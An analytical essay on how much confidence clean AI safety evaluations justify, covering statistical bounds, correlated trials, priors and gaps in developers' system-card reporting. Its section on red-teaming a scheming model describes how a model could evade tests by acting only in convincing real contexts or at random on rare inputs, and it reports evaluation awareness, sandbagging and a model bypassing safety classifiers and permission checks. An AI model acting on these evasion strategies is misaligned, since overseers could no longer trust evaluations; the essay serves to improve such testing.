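A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight models. But Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal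 activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

The effect can also differ between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, which comes from a single environment, tentative. If it holds more widely, a sensitivity measured on Fable 5.1 would be a poor guide to Fable 5.2.

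Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of how those choices changed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory and whether they can tell evaluation from deployment.

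How much test recognition weakens a zero-failure result depends on what the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 45% of trials as tests, its failure rate in the evaluation is 0.55%, and 1,000 trials would still include at least one failure 99.6% of the time. If it recognises the test from something all the prompts have in common, it won't fail in any of the 1,000 trials.

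### Prompts that resemble each other

Trials can also share a weakness in part. Each extra prompt from the same template, or extra response to the same prompt, adds less information than an independent trial would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are worth about 294 independent ones.

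Kaur warns that this correction is rough and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate. The table applies both methods to 1,000 clean responses, five to each of 200 prompts.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound from that size | 95% upper bound, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 714 | 0.42% | 0.36% |
| 0.5 | 333 | 0.89% | 0.65% |
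| 0.9 | 217 | 1.37% | 1.23% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.49% | 1.49% |

Testers can't tell from the clean result which row applies. They estimate ρ by comparing how much results vary within groups and between them, and with zero failures the results don't vary. They have to take ρ from another model or test, or assume a value, so ρ works much like a prior.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give every prompt its own failure rate and its own beta prior, so they can estimate the failure rate of the worst prompt in a set as well as the average. But they treat the prompts as independent, so clean results on one prompt don't lower the estimated failure rate of any other. With a uniform prior for each of 200 prompts and five clean responses to each, there is an even chance that the worst prompt fails more than 61% of the time. An analyst who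 finds that figure absurd believes the prompts have something in common and needs a model that includes this belief.

The messages in an adaptive red-team campaign are extremely dependent on one another, because a wrong idea early on can spoil everything that follows, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. Ten clean campaigns of 100 messages each are 10 trials, which puts the 95% upper bound on a campaign's chance of success at 26%. They may still be better evidence than 1,000 fixed prompts.

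Kaur's example of unclear counting comes from the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive individual responses.

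### When more clean tests lower confidence

Salako and Zhao (2022) showed in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that if an assessor doubts the tests are independent, then under some prior beliefs a longer run of clean tests eventually makes the assessor less confident that the software is reliable.

They extended conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states part of a prior and takes the least favourable result consistent with it. In the earlier example, she was 90% sure that the failure rate was at most 0.0001 and wanted to claim that it was at most 0.001. Suppose she also allows a 1% chance that the trials are positively correlated.

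In the worst case, that 1% belongs to a system with a failure rate just above 0.001 whose trials are perfectly correlated, so that the first result decides all the others. Such a system passes the first trial 99.9% of the time and then passes every later one. Salako and Zhao suggest how something like this could happen in practice: the test cases might all be easy, or the software that checks the results might miss failures. The assessor's lowest confidence in her claim after n clean trials is

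(0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.09 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.999)

| Clean trials | Sure that trials are independent | 1% chance of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 20,000 | over 99.99% | 92.4% |
| 50,000 | over 99.99% | 38% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.4% |

At first, the clean trials rule out systems that fail independently once in 1,000 trials, and the assessor's confidence rises. But a system that fails independently once in 10,000 trials should produce about five failures in 50,000, so a clean run of that length counts against it too. A clean run is still likely if the trials are perfectly correlated, so the assessor ends up believing that something is wrong with the test.

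The fall in her confidence depends on the worst-case prior, which puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.0001. If she could justify putting it at zero, because the software might have no faults, her confidence would rise to 98.9% and stay there. A few failures can also help, because a failure among many successes shows that the trials are not perfectly correlated. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after many more clean trials.

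For an evaluation of 1,000 trials, the doubt changes the result by less than one percentage point. It becomes important when a developer uses a very long automated test to try to support a very strong claim. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, with 100,000 tests and no failures, a 0.35% prior probability of positive correlation raised the 99% upper bound from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 10.

### Inputs that the test leaves out

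To predict failures on inputs outside the test, the analyst needs an assumption that links those inputs to the test inputs. A simple one is that no kind of input is more than K times as common in deployment as in the test. The deployment failure rate is then at most K times the test failure rate. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound of 0.3% becomes 3% if K is 10 and 30% if K is 100. If K is above about 334, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information. If the test leaves out some kinds of deployment input entirely, the analyst has to add their whole share of deployment to the bound.

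Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, by two measures of similarity. This comparison doesn't give a value for K, and the real queries came from ordinary use. The test prompts might still be close to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

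Even ordinary queries can cause failures that a fixed test misses. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of query that cause failures, instead of individual prompts. A category might be "the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles". One model writes realistic queries that fit the category, the tested model answers them, and another model scores how badly the answers break a given principle. The search then moves towards categories with worse scores, while a filter removes queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

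They tried this on seven models and 12 principles, such as not being sexist and not encouraging illegal behaviour. In every setting, their two search methods found categories of prompts with higher failure rates than random sampling found with the same number of queries. One model was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when the question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A person writing test prompts by hand would be unlikely to think of that combination.

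These were lapses of character, not dangerous capabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a category makes up 1 in 100,000 real queries and the model fails on half of them. A random test of 1,000 queries would show no failures 99.5% of the time, yet 10 million uses would produce about 50. A directed search could find the category, but testers would still have to estimate how common it is before predicting a failure rate.

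### Red-teaming a model that may be scheming

Failures are hardest to find when a scheming model is hiding them in pursuit of its own goals. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that a red-team exercise that finds no failures is weak evidence against scheming.

The essay starts from a 20% prior that a model is scheming and sets a target of blocking 95% of scheming models. A clean result then has to be about 20 times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one, which would lower the 20% to about 1.2%. Redwood Research thinks red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2, which is the same as a sensitivity of 0.5 and leaves an 11% chance that the model is scheming.

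The test could miss the failure if the model acts only when it is sure that the situation is real. It might wait for a million-token context full of research papers and experimental results that testers would struggle to fake. The model could also act at random on a tiny share of inputs, which works even if it can't tell tests from real use. Suppose it acts on one in 100,000 inputs on average, testers run 1,000 trials, and people use it a million times. It has a 99% chance of passing the test and a more than 99.99% chance of acting at least once in deployment.

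Searching harder for failures may not solve the problem. With enough optimisation, testers can probably find inputs that make any current model behave badly, whether or not it is scheming, and it is hard to know what results to expect from an honest model. Training a model on adversarial examples weakens the evidence further, because the model may learn to recognise tests.

The best reply is that a scheming model has to hide successfully in every trial, and Redwood Research accepts that the first such models may be careless enough to fall for simple traps. If a model slipped independently in 1 trial out of 100, it would almost never get through 1,000 undetected. Acting at random also fails as a strategy when there are few chances to do harm. With only 100 opportunities, a model would have to act on about 3% of them to have a 95% chance of acting at least once, and 1,000 realistic trials would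 almost certainly expose it.

Developers can also keep looking after release, when the inputs are real. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception. The monitoring can detect some rare misbehaviour, since it caught the model working around safety classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But in those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. They are a positive control for careless rule-breaking, but a scheming model would take more care to avoid detection. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

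The disagreement is about whether a scheming model's mistakes would be independent across trials. A thousand clean trials are strong evidence against scheming if the model could slip independently in each one, but they are little more evidence than a single clean trial if it follows the same reliable strategy in all of them.

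## What evidence can justify a strong prior

To interpret zero failures, an analyst needs numbers that the test cannot supply, such as the value of a in a beta prior, or the probability, before testing, that the model has the capability. If these numbers favour release, the developer needs evidence for them from outside the test, which might come from earlier models, easier tasks, trends in AI progress or expert judgement.

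### Earlier models

If a company has built ten models and none had a certain dangerous capability, expecting the same of the eleventh assumes that the models are exchangeable, like the trials in nonparametric predictive inference. This means that their order carries no information, and the analyst can treat all eleven as draws from one population.

Littlewood and Strigini examined the argument from past success because software companies often use it to defend their methods. If each use of a method has the same unknown probability of producing an acceptable product, a uniform prior gives the same formula as in Laplace's sunrise problem. After n successes in a row, the next attempt has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. If ten models in a row have lacked a dangerous capability, the chance that the eleventh also lacks it is therefore 11/12, or 92%. The prior probability that it has the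 capability is 8%, which a clean campaign with a sensitivity of 0.9 would lower to 0.9%. But the record alone supports only a modest claim, since 99% confidence in the next attempt would take 98 successes in a row. Littlewood and Strigini add that the new product may not belong to the same population as the old ones, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

The formula also assumes that the analyst knows which earlier products were successes, when usually she knows only that they have not failed yet. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, allow for this. They treat building a system as drawing its failure rate at random from a distribution that describes the company's process, and try to estimate θ, the share of such systems that never fail. In their simplest version,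 every imperfect system fails at the same known rate π. The probability that k earlier systems each pass n tests is then

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)ⁿ]ᵏ

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only part of a prior for θ. If she says only that she is 95% sure that θ is at least 0.9, no record of success can raise her confidence, because the worst-case prior puts practically all its probability at 0.9. If she can also say she is 90% sure that θ is at least 0.99, she can learn from the record. The table assumes that imperfect systems fail in 0.1% of trials.

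| Earlier systems | Clean tests of each | Doubt that θ is at least 0.9, from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Testing the same ten systems a hundred times as much adds almost no evidence about a company's methods, while testing forty more systems adds a lot. But a company can't build forty systems just to gather this evidence.

When Zhao and colleagues drop the unrealistic assumption of one known failure rate, a record with no failures can lower an assessor's confidence. In one example, her doubt rises from 5% to 5.7% after ten systems show no failures. In the worst case, the record is evidence of a process that produces many systems reliable enough to pass the tests but not perfect. To get a useful result, she has to state more beliefs, including a firm upper limit on the share of such systems.

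### Why successive AI models are not exchangeable

Zhao and colleagues' best case for similarity is a product line that one team builds with the same methods and tools, under similar budgets and deadlines. AI developers, however, use more computing power, new data or new training methods so that each new model can do things its predecessor could not.

The order of the results therefore matters. If exactly one of four successive models has a capability, that model is much more likely to be the newest than the oldest, whereas exchangeability would make all four equally likely.

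The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a record of failure can go out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that frontier models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). An analyst who had seen ten models score under 1% and applied the formula would have been 92% sure that the next one would too. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous capability, but a prior based on failures at a dangerous task could go out of date in the same way.

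Earlier models are a better guide when the new one is a minor revision, built on the same underlying model with little extra training. They also provide stronger evidence for a capability than against it, because if the last model could do something dangerous, its more capable successor probably can too.

### Easier tasks

Testers can also base a prior on what the model fails to do. If a dangerous task requires a certain step, the model's success rate on the whole task cannot be higher than its success rate on that step. A 95% upper bound of 0.3% for the step is therefore also an upper bound for the task. Steps usually take less effort to test than whole tasks, so testers can run more trials. The argument fails if the model finds another route or a human user does the step.

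In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute set out a full argument of this kind for hacking. They begin with the easiest ways a model could enable serious harm, such as helping a person with some technical knowledge but no hacking expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. They argue that if the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.

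Testers then choose proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. They set the pass mark by estimating how well people at different skill levels would do without the model. Finally, they have to show that they brought out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools and training it on similar tasks.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the argument as true or false, and suggest that later work could attach probabilities. Suppose the argument rests on five claims and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If her doubts are independent, she should be 77% sure that all five hold. Without that assumption, the figure could be as low as 75%. That leaves up to a 25% chance that at least one claim is false, in which case the argument gives her no reason to think the model is safe, though it may still be.

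The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that an inability argument is good for systems with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, small errors in the choice of tasks or the pass mark matter more, and sandbagging is a more serious possibility.

Two models with identical clean results on the hardest task can deserve different priors if their results on easier tasks differ. Suppose one also fails nearly every beginner's challenge, and an assessor gives it a 1% chance of having the dangerous capability. The other solves everything except the hardest task, and she puts its chance at 50%. A clean campaign with a sensitivity of 0.5 lowers these probabilities to 0.5% and 33%.

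Barnett and Thiergart object to relying on easier "precursor" abilities, especially as a warning about future models. Developers hope a precursor will appear well before the dangerous ability, leaving time to add safeguards. But the two may appear so close together that no scheduled test falls between them, or one improvement in training may produce both at once.

These objections are weaker when the question is what the present model can do, since testers can try the dangerous task on it directly. Another of Barnett and Thiergart's objections still applies. A model that narrowly fails every component task may look safe but then learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. Testers can check for this by supplying the missing knowledge, but only if they know what is missing.

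### Trends in measured danger

Since AI models improve over time, an analyst could fit a trend to earlier results and base the prior on what it predicts for the next model. The trend will be too low if the tests have been missing capabilities. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how large this error could be.

They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. There are no false alarms in the model, so the estimate can never be too high. If the tests have the same detection rate r at every level, the chance that they fail to show that a model is past a threshold is

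e^(−r × d)

where d is how many levels past the threshold the model is. The table shows two of their scenarios, with a threshold of 5 and models that rise by one level per period.

| | r = 2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average lag before the tests detect the crossing, if they do | 0.5 periods | 1.5 periods |
| Chance that they still have not detected it at level 10 | under 0.01% | 8% |
| The same, if r falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |

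The last row describes evaluators who have lacked the resources to build tests for the most dangerous abilities. They would have a clean record at those levels mainly because they had done little testing there.

The estimate is also too low on average, by about 1/r levels. With r = 0.5, a model at level 6 gets an average estimate of about 4, which wrongly puts it below the threshold of 5. An analyst who knew r could correct for this, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a test's sensitivity is hard to measure, and they chose their numbers only for illustration. To limit both errors, they recommend splitting effort between tests near the current level of danger and tests for much more severe dangers.

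### Asking experts for a prior

Where data are lacking, risk analysts ask experts. An analyst can fit a beta prior to an expert's mean and a high percentile, as Winkler and colleagues did for the contrast agent. For example, if an expert expects a failure rate of 0.1% and is 95% sure that it is below 0.3%, Beta(1, 999) fits those estimates. The analyst should also ask for the median, to rule out a very small value of *a*.

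Small differences in the expert's answers can have large effects. If the expert had said 0.38% instead of 0.3%, the fit would be Beta(0.5, 499.5). After 1,000 clean trials, the chance of a million uses without a failure is 0.2% under the 0.3% prior and 3.9% under the 0.38% prior. Few experts could say whether they are 95% sure that the failure rate is below 0.3% or below 0.38%, but the choice changes the prediction almost twentyfold.

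Structured methods for eliciting expert estimates can at least make the reasoning behind a prior visible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts study the same material, make private estimates with written reasons, and then discuss their disagreements without having to reach a consensus.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a similar exercise on AI-assisted ransomware. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1. One expert estimated a quantity at a third of its baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate regardless of how hard a task the model was assumed to be able to do. The researchers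 could compare experts' stated confidence with their distance from the group's view, but they couldn't check whether the group was right.

### How accurate the experts have been

An expert is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Expert forecasts about AI have been poorly calibrated so far, with errors in both directions.

In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) made forecasts about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for four measures of AI progress. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% probability, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One unexpectedly fast period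 of progress could explain all four results, so they are not independent. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same error in an earlier contest that ran from 2021 to 2023.

Experts also underestimated an AI ability directly relevant to biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on that test.

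Forecasters made the opposite error about a trial of what people could do with AI's help. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many novices with AI would complete three core laboratory tasks. The median prediction was 27%, but the actual figure was 5.2%, slightly below the 6.6% for novices with only the internet. Virologists did worst, with a median prediction of 40%. Only four or five people in each group succeeded, so these rates are rough, but the result for novices with AI was still far below what most forecasters expected.

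These studies suggest that a prior for a benchmark should allow for more ability than experts expect, while a prior for real-world harm may need the opposite correction. Neither correction is reliable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own AI scenario, and they later raised the figure to 75%.

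Combining forecasts improves accuracy somewhat. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of the trend. Choosing forecasters for their short-term accuracy may not improve forecasts of longer-term risks, because that accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on those risks.

### Who should choose the prior

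*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the leaders of AI companies predicted the last 18 months of progress better than superforecasters or independent AI experts, and were only slightly too optimistic. They may know more about their models. But they also had a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress, whereas their interest favours a low estimate when the question is whether a finished model is dangerous.

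That interest can affect the evidence for a prior as well as the prior itself. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Bova and colleagues describe developers who dismiss early warnings as false alarms, especially when a deadline is close, and then design new tests to justify the dismissal.

One remedy is a sceptical prior, which deliberately starts from an unfavourable view of the model. If even a sceptic would accept the model after the clean result, the developer's own prior no longer matters. Suppose a model can be released only if the probability that it has the capability is at most 5%. A clean campaign with a sensitivity of 0.9 is enough for anyone whose prior probability was 34% or less. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the limit is 9.5%. Someone who starts at 90% would need three clean campaigns, each with a sensitivity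 of 0.9 and each liable to miss the capability for unrelated reasons. A sceptical prior also delays harmless models along with dangerous ones.

Another remedy is to have third parties check the choice of attacks, tasks and pass marks, as Goemans and colleagues suggest. Zhao and colleagues describe how a nuclear plant's operator and its regulator could negotiate a prior. They first agree on which quantities matter, then each states its confidence about them. In one example, the operator starts by putting the chance that the development process isn't good enough at 5%, and the regulator puts it at 10%. After a clean record from 50 earlier systems, these figures fall to 0.05% and 0.12%, so the disagreement hardly matters.

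In a second example, the operator and the regulator also disagree widely about how many imperfect systems could pass the tests. Given the same record, the operator's doubt is then 0.05% and the regulator's is 11%, slightly more than the regulator started with. The negotiation hasn't settled the dispute, but both sides now know which number they need evidence about. AI developers and regulators could use the same procedure, although they would rarely have anything like 50 comparable systems.

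Whoever chooses the prior should fix it before the test, because a prior written afterwards may already reflect the clean result, which would then count twice. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters in advance how different results of the laboratory trial would change their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the actual result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Recording answers in advance lets anyone check whether people responded to the evidence as they had said they would.

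Fixing the prior in advance does not help much if the developer already knows how the test will turn out. Developers often try tasks on a model informally before the official evaluation. A developer that has seen the model fail a hundred attempts can propose a favourable prior and then count another thousand failed attempts as fresh evidence. An outside assessor could prevent this by setting the prior before the informal attempts begin, or by asking for their results and counting them as part of the test.

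## What developers report and what they should state

An outsider can check a developer's reasoning about a clean result only if the developer publishes the numbers behind it. Developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports they release alongside new models. Recent cards contain many results with no failures, but for some of these they omit a number that readers need to calculate what the result implies.

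### Clean results with a count

Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Outside testers tried to get Fable 5.1, the more restricted version, to help with cyberattacks. A clean result in such a test is evidence about the safeguards, because the model clearly has the capability. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 worked from crashes in an old version of Firefox with some defences removed, and it wrote a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 245 of 250 trials.

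The testing company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 on two sets of tasks. The first had 24 scenarios, each a code file with a known flaw, and the attacker never obtained a working exploit. The second had 100 harmful queries and 100 "dual-use" ones, which could serve attackers or defenders. The attacker got useful information for none of the harmful queries and two of the dual-use ones. These counts are enough to calculate the bound and the posteriors:

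| Result | 95% upper bound | Mean, uniform prior | Mean, Jeffreys prior | 95th percentile, uniform | 95th percentile, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 24 scenarios | 11.7% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 7.6% |
| 0 of 100 harmful queries | 2.95% | 0.98% | 0.50% | 2.92% | 1.90% |
| 2 of 100 dual-use queries | 6.16% | 2.94% | 2.48% | 6.10% | 5.42% |

The first result is compatible with safeguards that fail in one out of nine such scenarios. The uniform and Jeffreys estimates differ by a factor of two when there are no failures, but by less than a fifth when there are two. All these figures depend on treating the scenarios or queries as independent, although one attacker tried all of them and may have had the same blind spot throughout.

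A second company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it over 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented flaw, and the testers never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone. If every request were an independent trial, the upper bound would be 0.046%. But in adaptive red-teaming a trial should be a whole attempt at a task, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts in its account of the exercise. If there were 20 independent attempts, the bound would be 13.9%, about 300 times higher.

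The number of failures is also debatable. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic judged to be permitted behaviour. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational. In four of those, they got a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied critical steps. The count is zero if a failure requires Fable 5.1 to do everything itself, but four if Fable 5.1 only has to contribute to a working exploit. Real attackers can also use two models. Anthropic replies that it expects weaker models to do about as well unaided, which testers could check by repeating the four sessions without Fable 5.1.

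A third company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts. It reported that "refusal behavior was consistently restrictive in cyber tasks" and that its testers could not produce anything an attacker could use as a weapon. The automated prompts might be close to independent, but the manual ones probably built on one another. To calculate a bound, a reader would need to know how many prompts of each kind there were and how the testers grouped them.

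A table in the same card gives the share of harmless requests that each model wrongly refuses. Every figure has a margin of error except the 0% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt. Anthropic could have used the rule of three to give an upper bound for that figure.

### Clean results in hours

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak is a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks a specific response.

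Hours can replace trials if the chance of a discovery is the same in every hour. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.003 discoveries per hour, or one universal jailbreak every 333 hours. A flat prior gives a 50% chance that another 1,000 hours of the same testing would also find nothing, as in Littlewood and Strigini's result for software. The Jeffreys prior gives a 71% chance.

However, the chance of a discovery probably doesn't stay constant. People learn as they work on a model, so 1,000 hours from one expert are very different from one hour each from 1,000 people. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 external testers, which averages about 12 hours each. Unless a few people worked far more than the average, this effort would miss an attack that takes a month of full-time work to develop. Developers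 who report total hours should also report how many people took part and the most hours any one of them worked.

Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests in an external partner's cybersecurity test, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The announcement omits the number of requests. With 50 requests, the upper bound on the compliance rate would be 5.8%, and with 5,000 it would be 0.06%. Rewriting each request in 30 ways would also add far more prompts than independent trials.

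### A bypass after a clean result

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, and the company suspended access for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company restored access on July 1 with a new classifier (an automated filter) that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

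The bypass did not contradict the clean result as Anthropic had worded it, because that result covered only universal jailbreaks, the most serious kind of failure. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, classed the bypass as minor, and wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. At launch, it had also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief testing window. But a reader could easily have taken "no universal jailbreaks" to mean that nobody could get past the safeguards.

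Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It describes such a jailbreak as universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that would greatly help an attacker. A developer can more easily record zero failures under this definition than under one that counts every universal jailbreak, although Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreaks either. Readers would learn more from a count at each level of severity. If testers tried equally hard on both, a model with ten minor bypasses and no serious ones is probably closer to a serious failure than a model with no bypasses.

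### What audits of disclosure have found

Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025, and calls the review preliminary. Only one result in them included exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None included the information about dependence between trials that a reader needs to interpret such a result. The Gray Swan counts are an improvement on the reporting in those documents.

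Some later cards still had gaps. VentureBeat compared what developers disclose about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates for attacks on each type of product. A relative improvement alone doesn't give a bound, because halving the success rate could mean going from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Mowshowitz complained that Google had described tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results, and that Anthropic's much longer card for Opus 4.5 did the same in several places.

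Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields that developers would fill in for each model and each category of harm. It covers the counts and trial unit, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between related trials, upper bounds with and without that correlation, how often the procedure succeeds against dangerous and acceptable models, and the losses and prior odds used to make the decision. Developers already have most of this information when they run the test.

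One field is for the strongest claim on a "claims ladder" that the test supports. The lowest rung is an upper bound on the failure rate, which any number of clean trials provides. The higher rungs include cutting the odds that the model is risky by factors of 2, 10 and 100. With Kaur's usual comparison between a risky rate and half that rate, 1,000 clean trials reach the top rung if the risky rate is 1%. If the risky rate is 0.1%, they support only the upper bound, because halving the odds would take 1,386 trials.

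The template has no field for results under other priors or for the stopping rule, although Kaur separately asks developers to register their sampling strategy and decision criteria before testing. The template also lets developers estimate the correlation between trials from the test itself. This is impossible after zero failures, so they would have to state an upper limit for the correlation instead, which Kaur also allows.

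### The confidence that safety policies imply

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a broader criticism of the policies that tell developers what to do with a clean result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, published it in a series in which writers give their own views. The essay reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions or described a process for putting probabilities on risks.

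Collman and colleagues also argue that in these policies companies confuse what they have measured with what is true. They show this by adding the missing words to quotations. Where Google DeepMind describes its precautions for models that "pose risks of severe harm", for example, they insert "we assess to" before "pose". If a test misses a dangerous capability, the model gets the precautions meant for a model without it, and the policies make little allowance for this error.

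They add that evaluations give a lower bound on capability, never an upper bound. The 95% upper bound is consistent with this because it limits how often the model fails under one test procedure, not what the model can do. The best performance testers have seen is a minimum for the model's capability, and after zero failures on a task, that minimum is zero.

Collman and colleagues suspect that developers avoid stating probabilities because honest estimates would show that they should stop building more powerful models. This suspicion about motives depends partly on their view that superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster, but the missing probabilities are a problem even for someone who rejects that view. Some of the policies have changed since the essay was written. For instance, it reviewed OpenAI's policy from December 2023, while METR's comparison two years later uses a second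 version.

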